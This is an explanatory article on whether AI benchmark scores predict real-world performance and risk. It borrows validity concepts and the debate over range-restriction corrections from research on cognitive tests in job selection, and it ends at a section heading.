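# How well benchmark scores predict the usefulness and risk of AI systems in use

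## What does it mean for a test score to predict performance?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. GSM8K, a well-known example, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. A model writes a short answer to each problem, a program checks whether it matches the correct answer, and the score is the share of matches. Other benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, require working code, or have a second model grade free-text answers.

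The practice is older than chatbots. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace it to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, needed to find out whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. DARPA swapped grand aims for concrete problems, published the data for building a system, and judged each system on data its builders had not seen. The score was an average, and it usually still is. For a model $f$ and $n$ test items, each with an input $x_i$ and a correct answer $y_i$, the error is

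$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a given answer. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the familiar percentage score is $1 - \hat{R}(f)$.

Benchmark scores now inform decisions well outside research. Reuel points out in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* that developers use them to guide training and users rely on them when choosing a model. The EU's AI Act also lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings heavier obligations.

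Few of these people care about the test questions themselves. Reuel's example is GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it reported a score of 87 per cent on GPQA under the heading of graduate-level reasoning. One reader might take that score as a measurement of reasoning, another might conclude that the model can write a research paper, and a third that it can do high-school homework. Reuel doubts even the first of these predictions, since multiple-choice questions in three subjects may not test reasoning at all.

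### Predictor, criterion and correlation

Personnel psychologists, who have tested job applicants for a century, call the test score the *predictor*. The *criterion* is the real outcome that the tester wants to forecast, or a measure that stands in for it. The criterion might be a supervisor's rating of a worker, which has faults of its own, or the share of customer requests that an AI model resolves correctly. The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between predictor and criterion across the people or models tested. Psychologists still dispute how large it is for human workers.

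To compute a correlation, one first converts each variable to standard units, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of spread). The correlation $r$ is then the average product of the two:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{x,i}\, z_{y,i}$$

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that all points lie on one rising line. Calculating it involves subtracting each variable's average, which removes its level, and dividing by its spread, which removes its scale. A correlation therefore cannot show whether a score of 80 means 80 per cent success, 38 per cent or 5.

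An invented example makes the loss visible. Five models take a benchmark and then attempt real tasks of the kind the benchmark is about.

| Model | Benchmark score (%) | Real tasks completed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 38 | 42 |
| E | 90 | 50 | 40 |

The correlation between scores and success is about 0.96, which is very high by the standards of psychology. But the scores overstate success by about 35 points on average, and the best model fails at half its tasks.

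The scores in the table can be used to make three separate predictions. They put the models in nearly the right *order*, with only C and D reversed among the ten possible pairs. Their predictions of the *level* of success are badly wrong. They also mispredict the *size of the differences* between models, and the errors are irregular. Each step up the table adds ten points of benchmark score, while real success changes by 5, 15, −2 and 12 points.

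Which error matters depends on the decision. A firm that has already decided to automate a task and is choosing a model needs only the correct order. A firm deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised needs the correct level, as does a regulator setting a threshold. Someone deciding whether a ten-point lead justifies twice the price needs the correct difference. With data on real success, one could correct the level by fitting a line, which here is roughly success = 0.73 × score − 16.5. But data for several models are usually missing, and the next model may not fall on the line. Five models are also too few for a precise estimate. By the usual approximation, the 95 per cent interval around the correlation of 0.96 runs from about 0.47 to nearly 1.

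ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was for years the main benchmark in computer vision. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that when researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures but kept the same ranking. The gaps between models were less stable than the ranking. Many of the photographs show several objects but carry only one label, and the gaps shrank when experts supplied all the plausible labels. On this evidence, Freiesleben and Zezulka accept ImageNet as a guide to how models rank in image classification, but not to their absolute error rates.

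When models score close together, though, their ranking is largely due to chance. The second case is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which entrants submitted 160 models to predict how children's lives had turned out at age 15. All did poorly, and many did about equally poorly. When the organisers redrew the test set at random from the same data, the top-ranked model for school grades changed more than half the time.

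### From a correlation to a chance

A correlation is hard to picture, and the psychologist William Dunlap proposed in 1994 to turn it into a probability. Pick two people, or two models, at random. The chance that the one with the higher test score is also the better performer is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

provided that the two variables are bivariate normal, meaning roughly that they form a joint bell curve. The derivation is a piece of geometry. Take the difference between the two models on the test and the difference between them on the job, both in standard units. These two differences also have correlation $r$, and one can draw them as the readings of a single random arrow along two axes that stand at an angle of $\arccos(r)$ to each other. The arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. The two readings have opposite signs for a fraction $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of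 all directions, and what remains is the formula above.

The chance is 56 per cent at $r = 0.2$, 67 per cent at $r = 0.5$ and 80 per cent at $r = 0.8$, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. *CL*, a teaching note on the statistic (Wuensch, 2015), gives the example of fathers' and sons' heights, which correlate at 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, the chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's is 63 per cent. For the five invented models the rule gives about 90 per cent, which happens to match the nine pairs out of ten, although the rule assumes a bell curve and the five scores are evenly spaced.

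Buyers seldom face a random pair, however. They compare the top few models, whose scores lie close together, and there the chance is lower. Under the same assumption, if two scores are $d$ standard deviations apart, the probability that the higher scorer performs better is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $r = 0.5$ and a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation, that comes to 53 per cent. With a gap of two standard deviations it is 79 per cent.

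A decision-maker who requires a minimum level of performance needs to translate the correlation in another way, into the chance of reaching that level. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, compute this chance for people who score above a chosen level on another measure. Their example uses a correlation of 0.767 between the ACT, a US college admission test, and the entrance test of the US military. At that correlation, a recruit who scores above 22 on the ACT, which is slightly better than average, has an 83 per cent chance of landing in the upper half on the military test but only a 43 per cent chance of landing in the top fifth.

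### What counts as evidence

All this assumes that $r$ is known. A score first needs *reliability*, which means consistency when someone repeats the measurement or another judge makes it. A score that changes from one run to the next cannot predict much. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their own results on 14 benchmarks with those of HELM, an older collection of benchmark runs. The two sets of rankings agreed fairly well on ten benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the average was 0.25 on the other four. The likely cause is that HELM's prompts included worked examples and the newer prompts did not, so models phrased their answers differently and an exact-match scorer marked them differently. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so the figures are rough.

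The US government's rules on hiring tests, *General standards for validity studies* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008), recognise three kinds of evidence that a test is valid. *Criterion validity* rests on data showing that scores predict, or correlate with, important elements of job performance. (Psychologists call it *predictive* if the performance comes later and *concurrent* if both are measured at the same time.) *Content validity* rests on showing that the test is a representative sample of the job. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and for hiring, that ability must also matter for the work. Under the rules, evidence good enough for a pass/fail screen may be too weak for ranking candidates, a distinction missing from most leaderboards.

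A benchmark can lack construct validity without anyone noticing. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that one cannot tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across 53 models, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a customer may well mistake better reasoning for less bias.

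Studies of criterion validity are rarer. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 open-weight models on four commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that ought to draw on common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or tracking what a character falsely believes. They then tested whether adding the commonsense scores to model size and scores on unrelated benchmarks improved predictions of how a model family left out of the fitting would do on those tasks. The commonsense scores helped consistently on only a few tasks, including false beliefs and the physical plausibility of stories, and helped little with sarcasm. Removing or rewriting ambiguous or flawed benchmark questions did not improve the predictions. The eight tasks were themselves short multiple-choice tests, one with only 31 items, so the study does not show whether benchmark scores predict performance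 at work.

Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the inference from a benchmark score to its use into steps, each with its own conditions. *Generalisation* goes from the test items to new items of the same kind. It is justified if the model has not seen the test items and if there are enough of them, drawn independently and at random. *Extrapolation* goes to other benchmarks of the same task. *Conceptualisation* goes to the task itself, and requires the questions, the data and the scoring rule to reflect what doing the task well means. *Predictability*, a more specialised step, goes from the failure of every model to the conclusion that nobody could do better. The last step is *decision*. A valid score alone does not justify a rule such as "buy the top scorer", because the rule must also serve the user's goals, treat groups fairly and cause no wider damage. If any step fails, the whole inference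 fails, however strong the other steps are. Machine learning has good statistical theory for generalisation, but most problems with benchmarks arise in the later steps.

### Work, uplift and harm

Predicting performance from a test score is hard partly because people use one score to predict quite different outcomes. The outcome most similar to the test is the quality of the work a model does alone, because models also work alone on benchmarks, though on tidier problems.

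*Uplift*, the difference in a person's results with and without a model's help, is further removed from a test score because it also depends on what the person could already do and whether they can tell good advice from bad. A stronger model gives no uplift to a user who ignores it or who would have got the answer anyway. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) cites 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, in which systems with strong scores often failed to deliver dependable benefits. A collection of cases can show that such failures happen, but it can't be used to estimate their rate.

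Harm is the outcome least directly connected to the test. Misuse requires a motive, materials and time as well as a capable model, and serious cases are rare, which leaves little data for measuring any correlation. Greater capability could also raise or lower the risk, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes but be more useful to a criminal. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes an "evaluation gap" and concludes that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk".

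### What benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined how much of this evidence benchmark makers supply. It searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024 and narrowed 46,114 articles to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts coded these articles, recording the phenomenon under study, the task that represents it and the metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving word problems, and the metric is exact match.

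Of the articles, 53.4 per cent presented some evidence of construct validity. That count is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design better captured users' intentions. About 31 per cent compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Most articles (78 per cent) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness.

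Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is the easiest shortcoming to fix. A score of 87 per cent on 448 independent questions has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a system that scores 85 per cent might be just as good. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In separate work on 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST has demonstrated a statistical method for estimating a model's accuracy on questions beyond those in the test, and the uncertainty of that estimate.

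The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, so their figures do not cover some of the tests companies now use to compare their models.

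## How well do cognitive tests predict job performance?

Unlike most benchmark makers, personnel psychologists routinely compare test scores with job performance, and they have studied cognitive tests the most. These tests consist of short problems in reasoning, arithmetic or vocabulary. Psychologists treat the total score as a measure of general cognitive ability, roughly the ability to reason, solve problems and learn.

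In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised the research on 19 ways of choosing staff and put the validity coefficient of cognitive tests at 0.51, which became the accepted figure. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled only studies from this century and estimated 0.22. Under Dunlap's rule from the previous section, the higher scorer of two random applicants is the better worker 67 per cent of the time with a coefficient of 0.51, 60 per cent with 0.31 and 57 per cent with 0.22.

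Most of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31 comes from a change in the statistical corrections. The further fall to 0.22 comes mostly from lower correlations in the raw data.

### How 0.28 became 0.51

The figure of 0.51 comes from Hunter's 1983 report on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests that US employment offices used to guide job seekers. Over several decades, the US Employment Service ran more than 700 studies of the battery. In most of them, researchers tested people who already held a job and asked supervisors to rate their work on a standard form. Hunter analysed the 515 earlier studies, and Schmidt and Hunter took their figure from the jobs of medium complexity, where the average correlation was 0.28.

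Psychologists want to know something slightly different, which they call *operational validity*: the correlation between test scores and true performance among everyone who applies. A raw correlation usually understates it, partly because ratings contain error. When two supervisors rate the same workers, their ratings correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Random error in a rating has nothing to do with the test score, so it dilutes the correlation. Charles Spearman published the remedy in 1904:

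$$r_c = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the criterion. With a reliability of 0.60, the observed correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.28 / 0.775, or about 0.36. The formula does not correct for errors in the test, because an employer has to choose people with the test as it is.

Range restriction also lowers the raw correlation. A firm that hires only high scorers has no low scorers on its staff to compare them with. Its workers still differ in motivation, experience and luck, so test scores account for a smaller share of the differences in their work. The standard correction covers *direct* restriction, where the firm hired on the test itself. It assumes that performance rises by the same amount per test point among applicants and employees, and that the scatter around that line is also the same. The two groups then differ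 only in their spread of scores. Let $U$ be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by that among employees. The ratio of predictable to unpredictable variation in performance is $r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ among employees, and among applicants it is $U$ times as large:

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{1-R^2}} = U\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

Solving for $R$, the correlation among applicants, gives

$$R = \frac{U r}{\sqrt{1 + (U^2 - 1)\,r^2}}$$

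Hunter estimated that the spread of employees' scores was 0.67 times that of applicants' scores, so $U$ is about 1.49. With $r$ = 0.36, the formula gives 0.50, close to the published 0.51. The correction for rating error has to come first because researchers measure how well supervisors agree using ratings of employees, whose range is already narrow.

The headline correlation of 0.51 starts from an observed correlation of 0.28. The correction for rating error adds 0.08, and the correction for range restriction adds 0.15. The difference looks larger in terms of variance, because a correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in performance and one of 0.51 for about 26 per cent.

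Hardly anyone disputes the correction formulas, but researchers disagree about the inputs. Some assume a rating reliability of 0.52, which raises the raw correlation by 39 per cent, while 0.60 raises it by 29 per cent. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which reviewed the GATB in 1989, preferred 0.80, which raises it by only 12 per cent. The less reliable supervisors' ratings are assumed to be, the higher the corrected correlation. Whether supervisors' errors are random is a separate dispute. In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, Schoen calls it dubious to use corrected figures for selection at all.

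### The overcorrection argument

Computing $U$ requires the spread of scores among applicants. Studies that test applicants and follow them into the job can supply it. Studies that test existing employees usually can't, because they have no scores for the people the firm turned away. Researchers who pooled many studies averaged $U$ over the studies that reported it and applied that average to every study in the pool. This was unsound because the studies that reported $U$ weren't a random sample. Nearly all of them tested applicants, while about 80 per cent of the studies in a typical pooled analysis tested existing employees.

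A European analysis from 2003 shows how much this can matter. The researchers found 120 studies of cognitive tests but had estimates of $U$ for only 20, averaging 1.61. They applied that average to all the studies, which, together with the correction for rating error, raised the mean correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. Yet 78 per cent of the studies had tested existing employees rather than applicants. The researchers had also inferred about half of the estimates of $U$ from hiring rates, as if each firm had chosen people by the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked that kind of inference against data from 174 American colleges, which made offers to 62 per cent of applicants on average. $U$ would have been 1.54 if the colleges had selected only on the SAT, an admission test, but the true average was 1.2.

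All this would be harmless if existing employees had also lost much of their spread. Sackett and colleagues argue that they usually have not. Suppose that a firm hired people by some other method $z$, such as an interview. Selection on $z$ narrows the range of test scores only indirectly. Their two-step calculation reduces to

$$u_x = \sqrt{1 - r_{zx}^2\,(1 - u_z^2)}$$

where $u_x$ is the share of the spread in test scores that survives hiring, $u_z$ is the same share for $z$, and $r_{zx}$ is the correlation between $z$ and the test. Only the variation that the test shares with $z$ can shrink. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between different selection methods were around 0.50, which means that the two methods share a quarter of their variance. Even if everyone hired had exactly the same interview score, the spread of test scores would still be 87 per cent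 of its original size. If the firm hires three applicants in ten, it is 90 per cent, and measurement error in the test pushes it a little higher. By contrast, a firm that hires the top half on the test itself leaves only 60 per cent.

This makes Hunter's 0.67 look strange. Most GATB studies tested existing employees, and in the rest the employers never saw the scores, so any restriction had to be indirect. Even with an error-free test, firms could have reached 0.67 only by using a selection method that correlated at 0.8 with the GATB and hiring just one applicant in twenty. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the employees from all jobs and used their combined spread as a stand-in for the spread among applicants to each job. The 1989 committee had already objected that this describes the national workforce, which may be more varied than the applicants for a particular job. In 264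 later GATB studies the employees' spread was 0.94.

Sackett and colleagues therefore follow what they call the *principle of conservative estimation*. Without a sound basis for estimating the restriction, a researcher should make no correction for it and should say that the result is probably somewhat low. They accept a small underestimate to avoid a possibly large overestimate. Applied to four collections of studies, the principle leaves only the correction for rating error:

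| Studies | People | Observed correlation | Corrected for rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATB, earlier | 38,620 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| GATB, later | 38,251 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Europe | 9,554 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| United Kingdom | 2,469 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The average, weighted by the number of people, is 0.31. Dropping Hunter's range correction lowers the estimate from 0.51 to 0.36. The remaining drop of 0.05 comes from including jobs of every complexity, more recent studies and European studies. The estimate rises from 0.31 to 0.36 if ratings are assumed to be less reliable and range restriction is assumed to be the most indirect that Sackett and colleagues find plausible.

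*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a firm that combines six selection methods, including a cognitive test, a structured interview and an integrity test. Giving the cognitive test no weight lowers the validity of the combination from 0.61 to 0.56 on the revised figures, compared with a drop from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old ones. The smaller drop matters to employers because, of the methods compared, cognitive tests show the largest average difference between Black and White test-takers, at 0.79 standard deviations. US employers who wanted a diverse staff had long believed that they would have to accept much worse predictions.

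### The case for a higher figure

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, described conditions under which studies of existing employees have substantial range restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, agree that these conditions exist but doubt that they are typical. They endorse a correction wherever the necessary data are available. The effect becomes sizeable when the original hiring method correlates at about 0.70 or more with the test. A firm can reach that level quite easily, for instance if it hired on the equally weighted sum of a cognitive test and an unrelated personality test, or is checking a new supplier's version of a test it already uses.

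So much depends on how many of the firms had already used cognitive tests in hiring. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, point out that employers periodically re-examine tests already in use. In such cases, the test under study can be nearly the same as the hiring method. But study reports seldom describe how the firm hired its workers, so neither side can count these cases.

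Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, rely on a comparison between studies of applicants and studies of existing employees. If range restriction were severe among applicants whom firms later hired and trivial among existing employees, correlations should be lower in the studies of applicants. Earlier pooled analyses found them about equal. In one on clerical jobs, the averages were 0.23 for applicants and 0.21 for existing employees. This is decent evidence that restriction is similar in both kinds of study, but it doesn't show that it is large in both. Oh and colleagues also note that few firms select on a single test, which would make restriction mostly indirect in studies of applicants too.

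They also cite earlier work that bears more directly on the size, in which the average spread of scores among employees was about 0.7 of the applicants' for cognitive tests and about 0.9 for personality tests. But if Sackett and colleagues are right about where such ratios come from, this average may mostly reflect studies of applicants.

Ones and Viswesvaran also defend Hunter's figure of 0.67. The GATB manual reports a standard deviation for every study, so Hunter measured the narrow spread among employees rather than assuming it. But he compared it with the spread in the workforce as a whole, not among applicants for each job. To correct for this, the defenders can use a 1994 study that Sackett himself co-wrote, which found that applicant pools for single jobs were on average only 10 per cent less varied than the whole workforce. This adjustment raises Hunter's figure to about 0.74 and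 the result of the worked example to 0.46, much closer to 0.51 than to 0.31.

This is a problem for the lower estimate. If applicants to one job were nearly as varied as the whole workforce, and employees in that job were much less varied, something must have reduced the variation. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, suggests that people drift into jobs that suit their ability. Such drift would justify the correction if it happens after people apply, because some struggle and leave while others win promotion. But if people sort themselves before applying, the applicant pool is already narrow and an employer needs no correction. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, doubt that people sort themselves by ability at all, since most judge their own ability poorly. They concede that nobody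 has a solid explanation for the 0.67.

Cucina and Hayes also point out, in Hunter's favour, that employment offices used the GATB to advise people who could go into almost any job. For that purpose, the whole workforce is arguably the right comparison group. An employer choosing among applicants for one post is asking about a different population from a careers adviser, so the correct answer can be different for each.

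Job complexity matters as well. Ones and Viswesvaran list the GATB results by type of job, with two versions of the correction:

| Type of job | Studies | Observed correlation | Corrected, direct restriction | Corrected, indirect restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Technician and skilled | 151 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
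| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Cognitive tests predict performance better in more complex jobs. This pattern appears in the raw correlations, so it doesn't depend on how one corrects for range restriction. An average over all jobs therefore understates how well the tests predict the performance of managers and overstates how well they predict that of unskilled workers. Kulikowski objects that Sackett and colleagues compared their average for all jobs with an older figure for jobs of medium complexity. They did so because the published figures for other selection methods also cover all jobs. But this choice can explain at most the 0.05 difference between the two figures that remains after undoing the range correction.

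The last column of the table uses a method that Hunter, Schmidt and Huy Le published in 2006. When a firm hires on something other than the test, selection acts on people's real ability and not on the random error in their test scores. The error keeps its full spread and hides part of the narrowing. If the test has reliability $r_{xx}$ among applicants, the spread of real ability among employees, as a share of the applicants', is

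$$u_T = \sqrt{\frac{u_x^2 - (1 - r_{xx})}{r_{xx}}}$$

With an observed spread of 0.67 and a test reliability of 0.80, $u_T$ is only 0.56. The method then removes test error from the correlation, applies the range formula with $U = 1/u_T$, and puts the test error back. The same starting correlation of 0.28 can thus lead to very different results, depending on what one assumes about the spread (all rows use a rating reliability of 0.60):

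| Assumption about range restriction | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.36 |
| Spread of 0.94, as in the later GATB studies, direct formula | 0.38 |
| Spread of 0.74, Hunter's figure adjusted for narrower applicant pools, direct formula | 0.46 |
| Spread of 0.67, direct formula | 0.50 |
| Spread of 0.67, indirect formula, test reliability 0.80 | 0.63 |

For a given observed spread, the formula for indirect restriction makes a larger correction. This can be consistent with Sackett and colleagues' claim that indirect restriction has small effects, because indirect selection rarely makes the observed spread narrow. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the ratio of employees' spread to applicants', which few of the original studies recorded.

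Ones and Viswesvaran reject the principle of conservative estimation because "conservative estimates are by definition biased". They are right, and 0.31 is better read as near the low end of the plausible range than as a best guess. But an unbiased correction needs a credible ratio, which averages from unrepresentative studies don't provide. For an employer choosing among applicants to a single job, a value in the 0.30s seems more likely than 0.51, given how firms usually hire and the spread of 0.94 in the later GATB studies. The main reason to doubt this is the unexplained 0.67.

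### Lower correlations in this century

The data behind the 0.51 are more than 50 years old. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a mean observed correlation of 0.16. The correlation rises to 0.22 when every sample is corrected for rating error and only the studies of applicants are corrected for range restriction. In the older data that Sackett and colleagues used, the observed mean was 0.24. The drop from 0.24 to 0.16 is between uncorrected correlations, so a decision to skip corrections can't have caused it.

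In their 2023 article on selection systems, which drew on an early version of this analysis, Sackett and colleagues relay two possible reasons for the drop in validity. Manufacturing jobs have become rarer, and employers now care more about teamwork and other interpersonal work, which depends less on cognitive ability. Critics find this unconvincing. Cucina and Hayes call it a paradox that validity would fall as jobs become more complex, because test scores have always correlated more strongly with performance in complex jobs. Ones and Viswesvaran suspect that the recent literature is skewed, though they pose this as a question and give no evidence. Most specialists regarded the matter as settled by 2000, so researchers may since have published mainly surprising results or studies promoting new kinds of test.

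In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) offer an explanation for much of the paradox. They compared applicant pools for many occupations in four periods, using scores on the Wonderlic, a cognitive test for job applicants. Scores within the pools became steadily more alike, which they attribute to rising education. Employers who require a degree filter applicants by ability before testing them. National norms then greatly overstate the spread of scores among applicants, so corrections based on those norms are too large. Steel and Fariborzi estimate that range corrections are now minimal in about three quarters of cases.

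One analysis covered 649 validity coefficients from two cognitive tests, the GATB and the Wonderlic. Its estimates of how much of the variation in job performance cognitive ability accounted for ranged from 42.3 per cent in the historical corrected figures to 2.6 per cent in contemporary ones, equivalent to correlations of about 0.65 and 0.16. These results support neither side fully in the debate over large corrections, which may have been roughly right for applicants in the 1950s and 1960s but wrong for today's.

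If this explanation is right, cognitive ability may matter as much to the work as before, but tests of it separate applicants less well because the applicants have become more alike. A validity coefficient depends on the group tested as well as on the test. An employer who quotes the 0.51 in 2026 is quoting a result for an earlier group of job seekers, not for the people now applying. AI developers face a similar problem when they calculate correlations across a handful of similar leading models.

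### Variation between workplaces

An employer also needs to know whether an average from hundreds of other workplaces applies to its own. Correlations between the same test and job performance varied widely from study to study, so many psychologists used to think that a test's validity depended on the local situation and that every employer had to run its own study.

Schmidt and Hunter challenged this view in 1977 with the theory of *validity generalization*, which holds that much of the variation is noise. The standard error of a correlation is approximately

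$$SE = \frac{1 - \rho^2}{\sqrt{n - 1}}$$

where $\rho$ is the true correlation and $n$ is the number of people. The earlier GATB studies had 75 workers on average. If the true correlation were 0.25 in every workplace, studies of that size would still produce results with a standard deviation of 0.11, and about 95 per cent of them would fall between 0.04 and 0.46. A researcher who saw only the results could easily mistake this for real differences between firms.

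The method takes the variance of the observed correlations and subtracts the variance expected from sampling error and from differences between studies in reliability and range restriction. The square root of the remainder is the *residual standard deviation*, an estimate of how much validity truly varies. In the 201 GATB studies of semiskilled jobs, the observed standard deviation was 0.13, and removing sampling error left 0.01. Nearly all of the observed variation was sampling error, so an employer with semiskilled jobs of this kind could use the average validity with some confidence. In the 36 studies of professional and managerial jobs, the observed standard deviation was 0.16, and removing sampling error left 0.08.

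For cognitive tests across all jobs, Sackett and colleagues estimate a residual standard deviation of 0.14. Assuming a bell curve, 80 per cent of workplaces lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so the lower bound is

$$0.31 - 1.28 \times 0.14 = 0.13$$

and the upper bound is 0.49. In one workplace out of ten, the test should predict worse than 0.13, which makes it little better than a coin toss for choosing between two random applicants (54 per cent). In another one out of ten, it should do about as well as the old headline figure promised, or better. With the figures for this century, a mean of 0.22 and a residual standard deviation of 0.11, the lower bound drops to 0.08.

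The spread can change which method an employer should prefer:

| Method | Mean validity | Residual standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Cognitive test | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Structured interviews predict job performance best on average, but a cautious employer might choose a biographical questionnaire, which seldom predicts poorly. Cognitive and integrity tests predict equally well on average, but integrity tests are more likely to predict poorly. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary gave only averages, so readers could not see these differences in risk.

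Some of the remaining variation may be an artefact. Ones and Viswesvaran argue that if range restriction differs between studies and nobody corrects for it, the differences will look like real variation in validity. Other likely sources of variation are the mix of jobs, how well the test was designed and what supervisors had in mind when they rated "overall performance". Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look for studies of similar jobs and to consider a local study alongside the pooled average. A local study alone is rarely precise enough to establish a test's validity. With 75 workers, its margin of error is about 0.2 either way, wide enough to cover both 0.31 and 0.13.

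## How is good performance measured, and what distorts the measure?

The corrections in the previous section deal with random error in supervisors' ratings, but ratings have two other faults. *Criterion deficiency* means that the measure misses parts of performance that matter. For example, a supervisor who never sees a nurse's night shifts can't rate that part of her work. *Criterion contamination* means that things other than performance affect the measure, such as how much the supervisor likes the nurse. Contamination can raise a validity coefficient as well as lower it. If the supervisor knows that the nurse did well on the entrance test and rates her more kindly for it, the test will seem to predict performance better than it does.

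### Supervisors' ratings

Supervisors agree with one another somewhat more than the usual reliability estimate of 0.52 implies. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found a reliability of 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff. At 0.65, correcting for rating error raises a correlation by 24 per cent instead of 39 per cent. The correlation of 0.31 in the previous section assumed a reliability of 0.60. At 0.65 it would be about 0.30, so the revision matters little for the dispute over cognitive tests.

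Richardson and Norgate (2015), in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?*, object to the corrected figures more generally, partly because the corrections often rely on reliability estimates taken from the minority of studies that reported any. They would read a corrected coefficient as a theoretical maximum, the correlation one might find if perfect instruments existed.

They also doubt that disagreement between supervisors is error. One supervisor may value speed and another care, and both may be right about the worker. On this view, which they take from the psychologists Murphy and DeShon, the relevant figure is how consistently a single supervisor rates the same worker. That is about 0.86, and correcting for it raises a correlation by only 8 per cent. But this approach counts a supervisor's private tastes as performance. Cucina and Hayes (2024), in *E Pluribus Unum?*, point out that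 workers change supervisors and often report to several, so a firm mostly wants to predict what supervisors agree on. That seems right for hiring, and it favours using the lower reliability, which is based on agreement between supervisors.

Richardson and Norgate's most serious objection is that rating errors aren't random. They cite studies in which ratings varied with workers' height, facial attractiveness and ethnicity. In an analysis of salespeople, cognitive ability correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.04 with sales. Perhaps the supervisors were partly rating how clever people seemed, although sales also depend on the territory and the product. Self-confidence might also raise both test scores and ratings, which would produce a correlation between them even if ability didn't improve the work.

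Most faults in performance ratings weaken their correlation with a test. Faulty ratings can make a worthless test look good only if something other than performance affects both the ratings and the test scores. Richardson and Norgate suggest that self-confidence might be one such factor, but they don't estimate its effect.

### Work simulations instead of ratings

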